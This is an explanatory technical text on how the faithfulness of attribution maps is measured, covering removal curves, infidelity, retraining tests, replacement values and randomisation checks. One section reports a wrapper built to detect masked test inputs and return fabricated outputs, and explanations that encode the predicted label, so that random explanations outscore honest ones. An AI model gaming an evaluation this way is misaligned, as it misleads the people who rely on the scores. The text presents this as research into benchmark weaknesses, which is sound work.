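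According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion gives better scores to maps that concentrate on a small decisive region, while insertion gives better scores to more spread-out maps, because the extra context helps the model recognise an object on an empty background. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image.

### Applying the curves to words

In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues created "contrast examples" by removing the rationales from documents, and DeYoung and colleagues based comprehensiveness on these. They took the idea of removing more and more in order of importance from Samek and colleagues. The average text length in their datasets ranged from 16 words to nearly 5,000, so they removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of each text's words. They then averaged the drops in the model's score. For sufficiency, they did the same but kept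 only those words.

The table shows these averages for film reviews, for claims that a model checks against source texts, and for reports of clinical trials.

| Ranking | Film reviews: comp. | Film reviews: suff. | Claims: comp. | Claims: suff. | Trials: comp. | Trials: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.046 | −0.138 |
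| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.128 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | −0.001 | −0.026 |

On film reviews, every method clearly beats random order. On claims, attention weights have the same sufficiency as random order and almost the same comprehensiveness. A reader couldn't tell this from 0.122 and 0.037 without the scores for random order. LIME, which also works by removing words, does best on both datasets.

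The trial reports contain a real case like Explanation B. Attention weights agreed with the doctors' marks far better than gradients and LIME did, and those two methods did about as well as random scores. Yet deleting the words with the highest attention weights had no more effect than deleting random words. This is weak evidence against attention in general, because the classifier was poor (its F1 on the task was 0.429) and deleting words in any order barely changed its output. DeYoung and colleagues found that when a model performs poorly, the difference between a method's ranking and a random one tends to be small.

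### Testing the numbers as well as the order

Schinagl and colleagues point out that deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. A map that gives "throughout" 0.60 and "superb" 0.03 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.31 and 0.30, if both maps rank all the features in the same order. Two other metrics test whether the sizes of the scores are right.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation. They choose a number of features, draw many random subsets of that size, and compare two quantities for each subset *S*. One is the sum of the map's scores for the features in *S*. The other is the drop in the model's output when they replace those features:

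Faithfulness correlation = corr( Σ *φ*ᵢ for *i* in *S*, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*) )

Here *φ*ᵢ is the map's score for feature *i*. The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. A ten-word review has 252 subsets of five words, but an image has too many subsets to try them all. Bhatt and colleagues warn that a sample of subsets may give an inaccurate estimate.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, started from an earlier correlation of this kind and replaced it with an average squared error:

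Infidelity = average of ( *I* · *φ* − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)] )²

*I* is a random change to the input, and *I* · *φ* is the change in output that the map predicts. If the input records each word as 1 when present and 0 when absent, *I* · *φ* is the sum of the scores of the deleted words. A perfect map has an infidelity of 0, so lower is better.

Deleting the words of the film review one at a time shows how the two metrics differ. Suppose the model's score drops by 0.60 without "throughout", 0.03 without "superb" and 0.02 without "acting". It rises by 0.07 without "thin", and deleting any one of the other six words doesn't change it. The next table compares three maps with these drops. The map behind Explanation A, from which an evaluator kept the top three words, gives "superb" 0.30 and "throughout" 0.10.

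| Map | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Map behind Explanation A | 0.03 | 0.042 |
| Map that lists the exact drops | 1 | 0 |
| The same map with every score doubled | 1 | 0.037 |

Doubling every score leaves the correlation perfect but makes infidelity almost as bad as for A's map, which gets the importance of the words almost entirely wrong. Which measure is appropriate depends on what the scores are meant to represent. SHAP scores should add up to a difference between two predictions, so doubled SHAP scores would be wrong. The colours of a heatmap usually show only relative importance, so doubling the scores behind them changes nothing a reader would notice.

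The evaluator also has to decide which changes to try. Yeh and colleagues explain that changing small subsets of features tests their individual importance, while changing large subsets tests their combined importance. For images, they suggest removing whole squares, because the pixels around a single missing one contain nearly the same information.

The choice of changes can determine which explanation method scores best. Yeh and colleagues proved that if the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the map with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. If each change removes one whole feature, the best map scores each feature by how much the output drops when it is removed. If each change removes a random subset of features, with the subsets weighted in a particular way, the best map consists of Shapley values. An infidelity score therefore partly measures how closely a method's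 assumptions match the evaluator's choice of changes.

### Which direction is better?

| Score | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Drop in output without the rationale | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Drop in output with only the rationale | Lower |
| AOPC, most important first | Average drop as important features disappear | Higher |
| Deletion AUC | Average output as important features disappear | Lower |
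| Insertion AUC | Average output as important features return | Higher |
| Faithfulness correlation | Match between summed scores and drops, ignoring scale | Higher |
| Infidelity | Squared error of the predicted drops | Lower |

Papers don't always keep to these directions. Shanklin and colleagues reverse the sign of any score for which lower is better, so that a larger number always means a more faithful explanation. Readers also can't tell the direction from the name AOPC, because DeYoung and colleagues use it for both averaged comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and averaged sufficiency, where lower is better.

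A negative sufficiency score means that the model was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. Under the rule that lower is better, the gradients' −0.138 on trial reports beats a score of 0. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the rationale accounts for the model's original confidence might consider 0 ideal, since at −0.138 the rest of the text evidently lowered that confidence.

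### Patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers have made removal tests for images more like those for text. These models cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model processes words. An evaluator can therefore test an image of 196 patches in almost the same way as a text of 196 words, and can delete a patch from the sequence instead of painting over it. Schinagl and colleagues describe an explanation method that deletes patches in this way.

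Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, set the 196 patches to zero one at a time. They do this once from the most important patch down and once from the least important patch up, and subtract one area from the other:

Faithfulness = AUC (least important first) − AUC (most important first)

A higher score is better. In the four-patch example, the snow map would score 0.47 − 0.16 = 0.31 and the animal map −0.31. A random ranking would score about 0 on average, because reversing a random order gives another random order, so 0 serves as a built-in random baseline.

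Su and Luo tested their own method, BiCAM, which marks patches that count against a class as well as those that support it. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, BiCAM scored 0.382 and its closest competitor, AG-CAM, scored 0.369. AG-CAM would have ranked slightly ahead if the test had only removed the most important patches first, with an area of 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165. BiCAM's lead came from the other half of the test, in which the model kept more of its confidence as the patches that BiCAM ranked as unimportant were removed.

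### Random order and model confidence

Comparisons between models are harder, because a removal score depends on the model as well as the map. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) examined whether pruning, which sets a large share of a model's weights to zero, makes a vision transformer easier to interpret. Zhang pruned one model to different degrees, trained each version further to recover accuracy, and gave an unpruned copy the same extra training as a control. Zhang then used one attribution method to explain every version's predictions on 2,000 images, and repeated each deletion with the pixels removed in random order.

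| Model | Confidence in the intact image | Deletion AUC, map | Deletion AUC, random | Gain over random | Insertion AUC | Insertion AUC / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.18 | 0.599 | 0.770 |
| Extra training only | 0.889 | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.18 | 0.708 | 0.790 |
| 70% of weights pruned | 0.857 | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.14 | 0.662 | 0.766 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 0.591 | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.01 | 0.354 | 0.577 |

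The most heavily pruned model, with 90% of its weights removed, has by far the best (lowest) deletion AUC, 0.084, because the model is fragile. It loses its confidence almost immediately whichever pixels are removed first, and removing them in random order gives 0.093. Its maps are therefore hardly better than chance at finding the pixels that matter for deletion. The model also proved fragile when Zhang replaced a random tenth of the activations inside each model with their averages. The original model kept 76% of its accuracy, and the pruned one kept 2%.

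The model's confidence distorts insertion scores in a different way. Extra training without any pruning raised the insertion AUC from 0.599 to 0.708, but it also made the model more confident about intact images, so its curve could rise higher. After Zhang divided each image's result by the model's confidence in that image, the apparent improvement in the maps shrank to 0.02.

Neither correction works for both tests. Dividing the deletion AUC by confidence still makes the most heavily pruned model look best, at 0.131 against 0.265 for the original. Subtracting the random score from the insertion AUC also favours it, with a gain of 0.26 against 0.20. A paper that compares models therefore needs to report the raw scores, the random scores and the confidence, so readers can see which changed.

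When researchers compare several maps for the same model and images, the model's confidence and fragility affect every map's score, and the random result is the same for all of them. Researchers can therefore rank the maps without the random result, but they need it to tell whether even the best map is better than chance.

### What does sufficiency say about a model's performance?

Researchers also apply sufficiency to rationales that people marked, to measure how informative those words are to a model. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether sufficiency can be interpreted this way, using four small language models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) and 14 classification tasks built from six datasets. They expected models to do well on texts with low sufficiency scores, where the marked words are nearly enough for the answer. They also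 expected these rationales to be easy for a model to identify and useful in training.

The results for individual texts contradicted the first expectation. Correlations between sufficiency scores and correct predictions were close to zero or positive, so if anything, models tended to do better when the marked words were not enough on their own. Kamp and colleagues then compared the 10% of texts with the highest scores to the 10% with the lowest. On the task where training with rationales had helped each model most, accuracy was higher on the high-scoring texts by 75 percentage points for GPT-Neo, 62 for BERT, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

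Some of this pattern probably comes from the formula. Kamp and colleagues use the probability of the correct label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues use that of the predicted one. With two possible labels, if a model misclassifies the full text, the correct label has a probability below 0.5, so the sufficiency score must also be below 0.5. A score below −0.5 is possible only if the model got the full text wrong. These limits apply whatever the quality of the rationale. They do not explain why the gap was so small for two of the models, but they make the large gaps less surprising.

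Kamp and colleagues propose calling the score "contextual impact", because it measures how much the rest of the text contributed. The new name suits Explanation B. Its sufficiency of 0.55 shows that this model needed something else in the review, which happened to be a shortcut. "The acting is superb" may still be a good reason to call a review positive. Kamp and colleagues also note that a model may do well by using shortcuts in the context while the human rationale is perfectly informative.

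Sufficiency was no better at predicting how useful rationales would be in training. Kamp and colleagues trained each model to put its attention on the marked words, which improved average performance on 6 to 8 of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. Across the six datasets, only BERT showed a moderate correlation between lower sufficiency scores and larger improvements (−0.49), and with so few datasets this could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.33). Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a model could learn to pick out the marked words.

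One comparison seemed to fit Kamp and colleagues' original expectation. On HateXplain, all four models had lower sufficiency scores when given every word that any annotator had highlighted than when given only the words that all annotators had highlighted. The larger set usually gave better training results too. They infer that the disputed words carry useful information. They may be right, but the larger set also keeps more of the post, which tends to lower the sufficiency score even if the extra words are ordinary context. A control that added the same number of random words would have separated the two explanations.

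## When do removal tests mislead?

In a removal test, the evaluator treats a fall in the model's score as evidence that the removed words or pixels mattered. But removing them also makes the input strange. Deleting Explanation B from the film review left "The plot is thin but throughout", which isn't a sentence, and blacking out two patches of the husky photograph leaves black squares in it. Both inputs are probably out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the model saw in training, so the evaluator may learn little from them about how the model handles normal reviews and photographs. If the score falls, the evaluator can't tell whether the cause was the loss of the removed part or the damage to the input.

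### The choice of replacement value

Most image models need a value for every pixel, so an evaluator who removes a pixel must replace it with another value. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much this choice matters. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on one classifier, a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the test with different ways of replacing pixels. These included adding random noise, using a single value such as zero or the mean, averaging or shuffling nearby pixels, and keeping only part of the image's frequency content. The ranking of the attribution methods changed so much that an evaluator could pick a replacement to favour a particular method.

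The same thing happens in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so complex networks are not the cause. Suppose a model computes 2*a* + *b*, and the input has *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. Replacing *a* with zero lowers the output by 2, and replacing *b* with zero lowers it by 3, so the best deletion order starts with *b*. Gradient times input, a method that multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, scores *a* at 2 and *b* at 3, which is the right order for this test.

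If the evaluator subtracts random noise averaging 0.5 instead of inserting zeros, changing *a* lowers the output by 1 on average and changing *b* lowers it by 0.5, whatever the features' original values. The best order now starts with *a*. The plain gradient gives the same order, since the derivatives are 2 and 1.

| Deletion order | Output after each step, zeros | Average | Output after each step, noise | Average |
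|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* first (plain gradient) | 3, 0 | 1.50 | 4, 3.5 | 3.75 |
| *b* first (gradient times input) | 2, 0 | 1.00 | 4.5, 3.5 | 4.00 |

Picard and colleagues give general proofs for both cases. With zeros, the optimal methods include gradient times input and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the actual one and multiplies it by the difference between the two. With noise, they name the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Their proof for noise has a mistake. They add noise between 0 and 1, which raises the output wherever a weight is positive, so the reverse of the gradient's order gets the lowest deletion score. The example above subtracts the noise to avoid this. Their main conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on the weights alone with noise, and on the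 weights multiplied by the feature values with zeros.

Both orders are valid because setting a feature to zero tests the effect of removing it, while adding noise tests the effect of changing it slightly. The same choice between zeros and noise arises when measuring infidelity.

The insertion score is less reliable than it first seemed. Its ranking of methods for the ResNet50 was much more stable than deletion's across 11 replacement values and 14,000 explanations, although the theory for linear models predicts that both scores should be equally sensitive to the replacement value. To explain the difference, Picard and colleagues measured the distance between the model's internal representations of each partly filled image and the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images close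 to it. Insertion starts from an image that contains only filling, so any map that quickly brings the image closer to the training data scores well, whatever the filling was.

Some of this is unavoidable because a good map makes the insertion curve rise early, while filling still covers most of the image. Better maps therefore get more of their score from unusual images.

Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make results depend less on the replacement values. Su and Luo used essentially the same score for vision transformers. When Picard and colleagues tried it on 12 methods with 10 replacement values, the ranking of the methods still changed with the replacement value. Picard and colleagues think the ranking had looked stable earlier because Blücher and colleagues tested only replacement values that remove little information.

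### Can a filling remove information and still look normal?

A good replacement value has to remove the information in the pixels without pushing the image out of distribution. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the model's raw class scores fell, and found that none of the usual replacement values met both requirements. Those that removed more information also pushed images further out of distribution. Many of the replacement values weren't neutral, because the model still confidently predicted some class when they covered the entire image.

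Filling the removed region with a realistic background from a generative model fails on the wolf classifier that relied on snow. When the evaluator removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, based on the rest of the scene. The wolf score stays high, so a map that correctly highlights the snow gets a poor result. Removing the animal makes the problem worse, since snow then covers that part of the picture too. Picard and colleagues conclude that the filling should not depend on the image.

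One proposal is that the baseline, the image used to represent missing input, should depend on the model. The method searches for an image that makes every input to the model's last layer zero, so that the layer has no evidence for any class. During the search, it holds the strength of each spatial frequency at its average for real photographs, which keeps the result closer to a natural image. The resulting images differ greatly from model to model, and most networks evidently do not treat a plain grey square as empty.

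This filling balanced the two requirements better than the others did. However, the search may not find the best image, and Picard and colleagues did not test whether the filling ranks explanations correctly. Until someone does, a method's lead under a single replacement value is weak evidence that it is more faithful.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A different repair leaves the filling alone and changes the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a replacement value carries no information only if the model has learned to treat it that way. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

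1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's pixels, the highest-scoring ones, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means that the maps found more of the informative pixels.

They did this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, for 18 versions of attribution methods on three image collections, training five networks each time. Two controls ignored the model. One removed pixels at random and the other removed the edges in the image.

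In the random control, replacing 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random cut the classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A classifier that Hooker and colleagues retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Much of the information needed to name the object was therefore still there, and most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input.

They also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which placed the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 useless features had been removed.

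Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that ignores negative signals) did no better than random removal, and often did worse. SmoothGrad was no improvement. But two variants did far better than random removal on all three collections: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance.

ROAR results do not establish that gradients are useless, because ROAR tests a new classifier, not the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can make a good explanation score poorly. Suppose an evaluator deletes "throughout" from every film review and retrains the model. The new model can learn from "superb" and "acting", so its accuracy barely changes and Explanation C looks unfaithful, even though the original model relied on "throughout". A large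 fall in accuracy shows that the removed features held information that any model would need, but a small fall may mean only that other features held the same information.

### Evidence that survives removal

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) found another reason for the poor results. Many attribution maps give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so these features stay in the image, and the retrained model can use them to identify the class.

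For example, in a review that the model classifies as positive, the word "thin" counts against the prediction and gets a negative score, so it survives. In a review that the model classifies as negative, it supports the prediction and gets a high score, so the evaluator deletes it. "Thin" then occurs only in positive reviews, and the retrained model can learn that it indicates a good review. The model's accuracy stays high because the original maps scored the word correctly. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this for features that several classes share, and show examples with handwritten digits in which removal leaves a 7 looking like a 1 and a 9 looking like a 4.

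Even parts of the object can get negative scores. Most classifiers convert their raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a patch of fur raises the raw score for "wolf" but raises the scores for several other animals by more, it lowers the probability of "wolf".

The simplest remedy is to rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the sign. Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test with keep and retrain, in which the evaluator keeps the highest-scoring pixels, replaces the rest and trains a new classifier, so higher accuracy is better. The table shows accuracy in per cent on handwritten digits and two collections of small photographs, with 90% of the pixels replaced.

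| Images and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| Digits, keep and retrain (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, keep and retrain | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10, ROAR | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10, keep and retrain | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

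Under ROAR, every method does worse than random removal, as Hooker and colleagues had found. On CIFAR-10, the 10% of pixels with the lowest gradient scores are about as informative as the 10% with the highest, and both are more informative than a random 10%. This fits the explanation, since strongly negative pixels are informative too. When the evaluator keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, integrated gradients ranks first on all three datasets, though its lead on CIFAR-10 is well within the variation between training runs.

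Retraining from scratch is slow and discards the model the evaluator wants to study. Cai and colleagues therefore tried fine-tuning, which continues training the original model on a fifth of the altered images. An even faster version trains only the final classification layer, on a tenth of the images, and they estimate it is 100 times faster than full retraining. The frozen layers still process the image as they did in the original model, so the result depends more on what that model had learned. On STL-10, this version gave integrated gradients 36.3%, random pixels 15.3%, and the other two methods between 19% and 20%.

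The evidence that these tests are better than ROAR is partly circular, because Cai and colleagues counted expected results in favour of the tests but blamed an unexpected one on the explanation method. Based on the theory behind each method, they expected integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient. They took results that matched this ranking as support for their tests. But on a larger image model, the Swin transformer, integrated gradients did about as well as random pixels. They treated this as a fault in integrated gradients and suggested plausible causes, such as opposing contributions that cancel out along its path.

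### The shape of the removed area

Another weakness of retraining is that the classifier can learn from the outline of the removed area. If a map highlights a bird precisely, replacing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained classifier can recognise the bird from that shape. Rong and colleagues pointed this out in 2022 and proposed ROAD, a variant that fills the gaps so that they reveal less.

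Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the removed area affects the result even when the map contains no information about the model. They removed half of each image in a set of photographs of 200 bird species, then retrained. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. The rectangle would therefore have looked like a much better explanation, although neither choice used any information from the model. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, whereas a rectangle can hide a whole head or wing.

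A map that highlights compact areas should therefore score better than a speckled one, regardless of how well either explains the model. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring the maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. But it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, though some of the improvements were small. Among unblurred maps, smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the collection and the share of pixels removed.

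These findings suggest another explanation for why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well in the original study. Both methods discard the signs of the gradients, so strongly negative pixels are removed along with strongly positive ones. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring alone moved the basic methods from worse than random to slightly better than random. They also observed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Discarding the signs may explain part of the two methods' success, and the shape of the removed regions may explain much of the rest. If so, ROAR gives little evidence that these two methods describe the classifier more accurately than the others.

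Song and colleagues don't recommend abandoning these tests, but they want researchers to report each map's smoothness alongside its score. Their experiments covered only images, and words don't have outlines in the way that shapes in an image do.

### Training on masked inputs

An evaluator can avoid retraining for every explanation method by fine-tuning the classifier once to handle missing features in general. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) does this using inputs with random features removed. The random choice doesn't depend on any explanation, so it can't leak the label through the shape of an explanation map, and every method is tested on the same fine-tuned model.

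They then limit the share of patches removed in the test to the maximum removed during fine-tuning. If that maximum is 10% and an image has 196 patches, the test can remove at most 19. When an explanation selects 60 patches, the test removes no more than 19 of them, chosen at random, and averages the results over many such choices. An ordinary removal test would remove all 60 at once.

Zheng and colleagues tested their metric on good explanations to which they had added increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. Their metric recovered this ranking more reliably than earlier ones on images, text and time series. The ordinary test sometimes rated random explanations above good ones. However, limiting the number of missing patches doesn't ensure that they form a pattern like those used in fine-tuning, where the removed patches were scattered. Patches chosen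 from one explanation are often close together.

The fine-tuned model is still a substitute for the original. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid this by including masked text when they fine-tune a language model for a task, so the model they test is the one people will use. They leave half of each batch of texts intact. In the other half, they replace a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, with a mask token. The intact half preserves normal performance, and the masked half teaches the model to handle missing words.

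Before trusting a removal score, they check whether masking has made the test texts out of distribution for the model. They mask the texts as the explanation dictates, then use a statistical test to compare the model's internal activations on them with its activations on randomly masked texts. Passing can't prove that the inputs are in distribution, but failing would warn the evaluator that they may not be. They mask the top-ranked words in steps and recompute the explanation after each step, because a word may become important once a similar one has been masked. They count an explanation as faithful only if the model's performance falls further than it does when random words are masked.

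Masked training can't be used to score explanations of a model already trained in the usual way. It also changes what is measured, because a model trained with missing words may learn to rely on several clues where an ordinary model would use one. This matters little if the masked-trained model is the one in use.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from fine-tuning to a language model's entire training. Its eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore randomly masked tokens, so the mask token means "no information here" from the start. Removal tests use the same token as the replacement value. On standard benchmarks, the model comes within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of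 masking on performance, because masking is only one part of a larger redesign.

They also divide faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the explanation's scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when a feature is removed. Validity requires the model to have been trained on inputs with that kind of removal. Training on masked inputs is meant to ensure validity. Agreement still needs to be checked for each explanation method, because a model can handle masked text well even when an attribution map gives the wrong words high scores.

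### Raising the score without changing the explanation

All these repairs depend on the developer trying to be honest. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the developer wants a high score. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good once people make it their target.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency compare a model's outputs for the full text, the text without its rationale, and the rationale alone, but only the first output matters to users. Hsia and colleagues therefore put a wrapper around an existing model, using a second classifier to detect which kind of input it has received. This is usually easy, because a text with its top tenth of words missing doesn't read like a normal document, and those missing words on their own read even less like one. For a full text, the wrapper returns the original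 model's answer. It gives the original prediction a probability of 0 for a text without its rationale and 1 for a rationale alone.

A perfect wrapper would still return 0.90 for the full film review. Explanation B's comprehensiveness would rise from 0.05 to 0.90, the highest value possible, and its sufficiency would improve from 0.55 to −0.10. Explanations A and C would get the same scores with detectors trained for them, so all three would score as equally faithful even though none of their words had changed.

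The real wrappers were imperfect but effective. The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews and on Evidence Inference, ERASER's collection of clinical trial reports.

| Explanation | Film reviews: before | Film reviews: after | Trials: before | Trials: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

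Classification F1 did not change on either collection, and fell by at most 1.5 points on the other three that Hsia and colleagues tested. With the wrapper, random words score higher than any honest explanation in the table. Some figures may be copying errors, since the attention scores for the trial reports are identical to those for a fact-checking collection, but the wrapper raises scores for every method on every collection.

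A company that had to meet a minimum faithfulness score could deliberately use such a wrapper. A high score can also come from an accident of training, because a model's behaviour on normal texts does not limit its behaviour on damaged ones. For example, Zhang's heavily pruned vision transformer got the best deletion score because it was fragile.

One defence is to have the evaluator, rather than the developer, train the model used for scoring. EVAL-X, an earlier proposal, is a separate classifier that the evaluator trains on randomly masked texts with their correct labels. It then predicts the label from the explanation alone. It is meant to catch systems whose explanations encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. A full stop doesn't help EVAL-X predict the label, so its accuracy should drop.

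Hsia and colleagues got around this too. They took the model's answer and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that answer in the training data. With ten words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, compared with the model's 92.5%, just within the 10% drop they allowed. With 100 words, it matched the model. These words may be good reasons for calling a review positive, but the procedure uses only the model's answer. Any two models that agreed on a review would therefore get the same explanation, even if one of them relied on "throughout".

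### Is it cheating to optimise the score directly?

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, also aim for the best possible removal scores, but they change the explanation and keep the model fixed. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce attribution maps for a frozen classifier. For each training image, the network produces a map. The method picks a random number *k*, keeps the *k* highest-scoring pixels, masks the others and runs the classifier on the result. It then adjusts the network so that the classifier's output stays closer to its output for the intact image. Averaged over many values of *k*, these adjustments raise the area under the insertion curve. If both tests fill in masked pixels the same way, the deletion score improves by the same amount.

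The ranking with the best curve does not always identify the best set of *k* features. Møller and colleagues show that it does so for every *k* if the best set of *k* features is always part of the best set of *k* + 1. Text can easily violate this condition. For example, the best single word to keep from a favourable review might be "decent", while the best pair is "not bad". No ranking can put "decent" first and also have "not" and "bad" as its top two words, so even the ranking with the best curve will miss the best set for at least one of these sizes.

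On average, Ra-NEM's maps scored higher on insertion and deletion than those of the established methods. The case for Ra-NEM depends on accepting that the curves measure faithfulness. Anyone who does should want the map with the best curve, and has no reason to prefer a rule of thumb that finds it only by luck. Hsia and colleagues agree with this principle despite their own results. They argue that benchmarks exist so that people can optimise a metric within its rules, and that the metric is at fault if doing so brings no real improvement.

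Ra-NEM keeps the classifier frozen, so it has to find pixels to which the real classifier responds, whereas the wrapper fabricated the model's responses to masked texts. Ra-NEM's approach seems legitimate, but when a method has trained on the insertion curve, doing well on that curve shows mainly that the training worked. Møller and colleagues therefore report other tests as well, including how stable the maps are under small changes to the image and whether they change when the classifier's weights are randomised. Another of these tests looks for the smallest set of pixels whose deletion matters, but this is also a removal test, so it adds little independent support.

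Optimising the score directly also inherits every fault of the replacement value. Møller and colleagues follow the usual practice of replacing pixels with zeros for deletion and with blur for insertion. If most of the insertion score comes from images far from the training data, a network that maximises it may learn which pixels make the classifier confident about a mostly blurred picture, and these need not be the pixels that determine its prediction on a normal one.

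For text, Zhou and Shah proposed searching for the order of masking words that most reduces a model's performance. On an ordinary model, this search could succeed by finding the gaps that the model handles worst. Madsen and colleagues (2023) run the same search on a model trained with masked words, which makes it more likely to find the words that the model's predictions depend on.

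## Can an explanation be tested where the right answer is known?

A removal test infers what a model relied on from its behaviour on damaged inputs. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by building part of the answer into the experiment. They can replace a model's learned weights with random numbers and check that its explanations change. They can also train a model to rely on a feature they inserted and check whether the explanation identifies it, or construct a task in which only one part of each input contains information about the label. These tests are better at identifying bad explanation methods than at confirming good ones, because each checks only one condition that a faithful explanation must meet.

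### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so if a method draws the same map after someone replaces them with random numbers, the map can't depend on that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the layer nearest the output, recomputed the map and measured its similarity to the original. They then worked down through the network, one layer or block at a time, until all the weights were random. In a second version, they randomised each layer on its own and left the rest intact.

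On a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the weights were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a model, and found that the methods that failed the test produced the most similar maps.

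For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the similarity measure included the signs of the scores. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the model were randomised, and the maps remained similar when signs were ignored. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the pixel's own value, so the zero-valued background of a handwritten digit scores zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit stays visible.

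They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and a person could easily have accepted that highlighting as an explanation.

### Why a bigger change is not always better

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against ranking methods by how much their maps change. One of the 2018 similarity measures was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and gives 1 for identical pictures and about 0 for unrelated ones. A method that drew independent random numbers every time would produce unrelated maps, so it would get a nearly perfect result while explaining nothing. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which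 may partly explain why they do well on this test.

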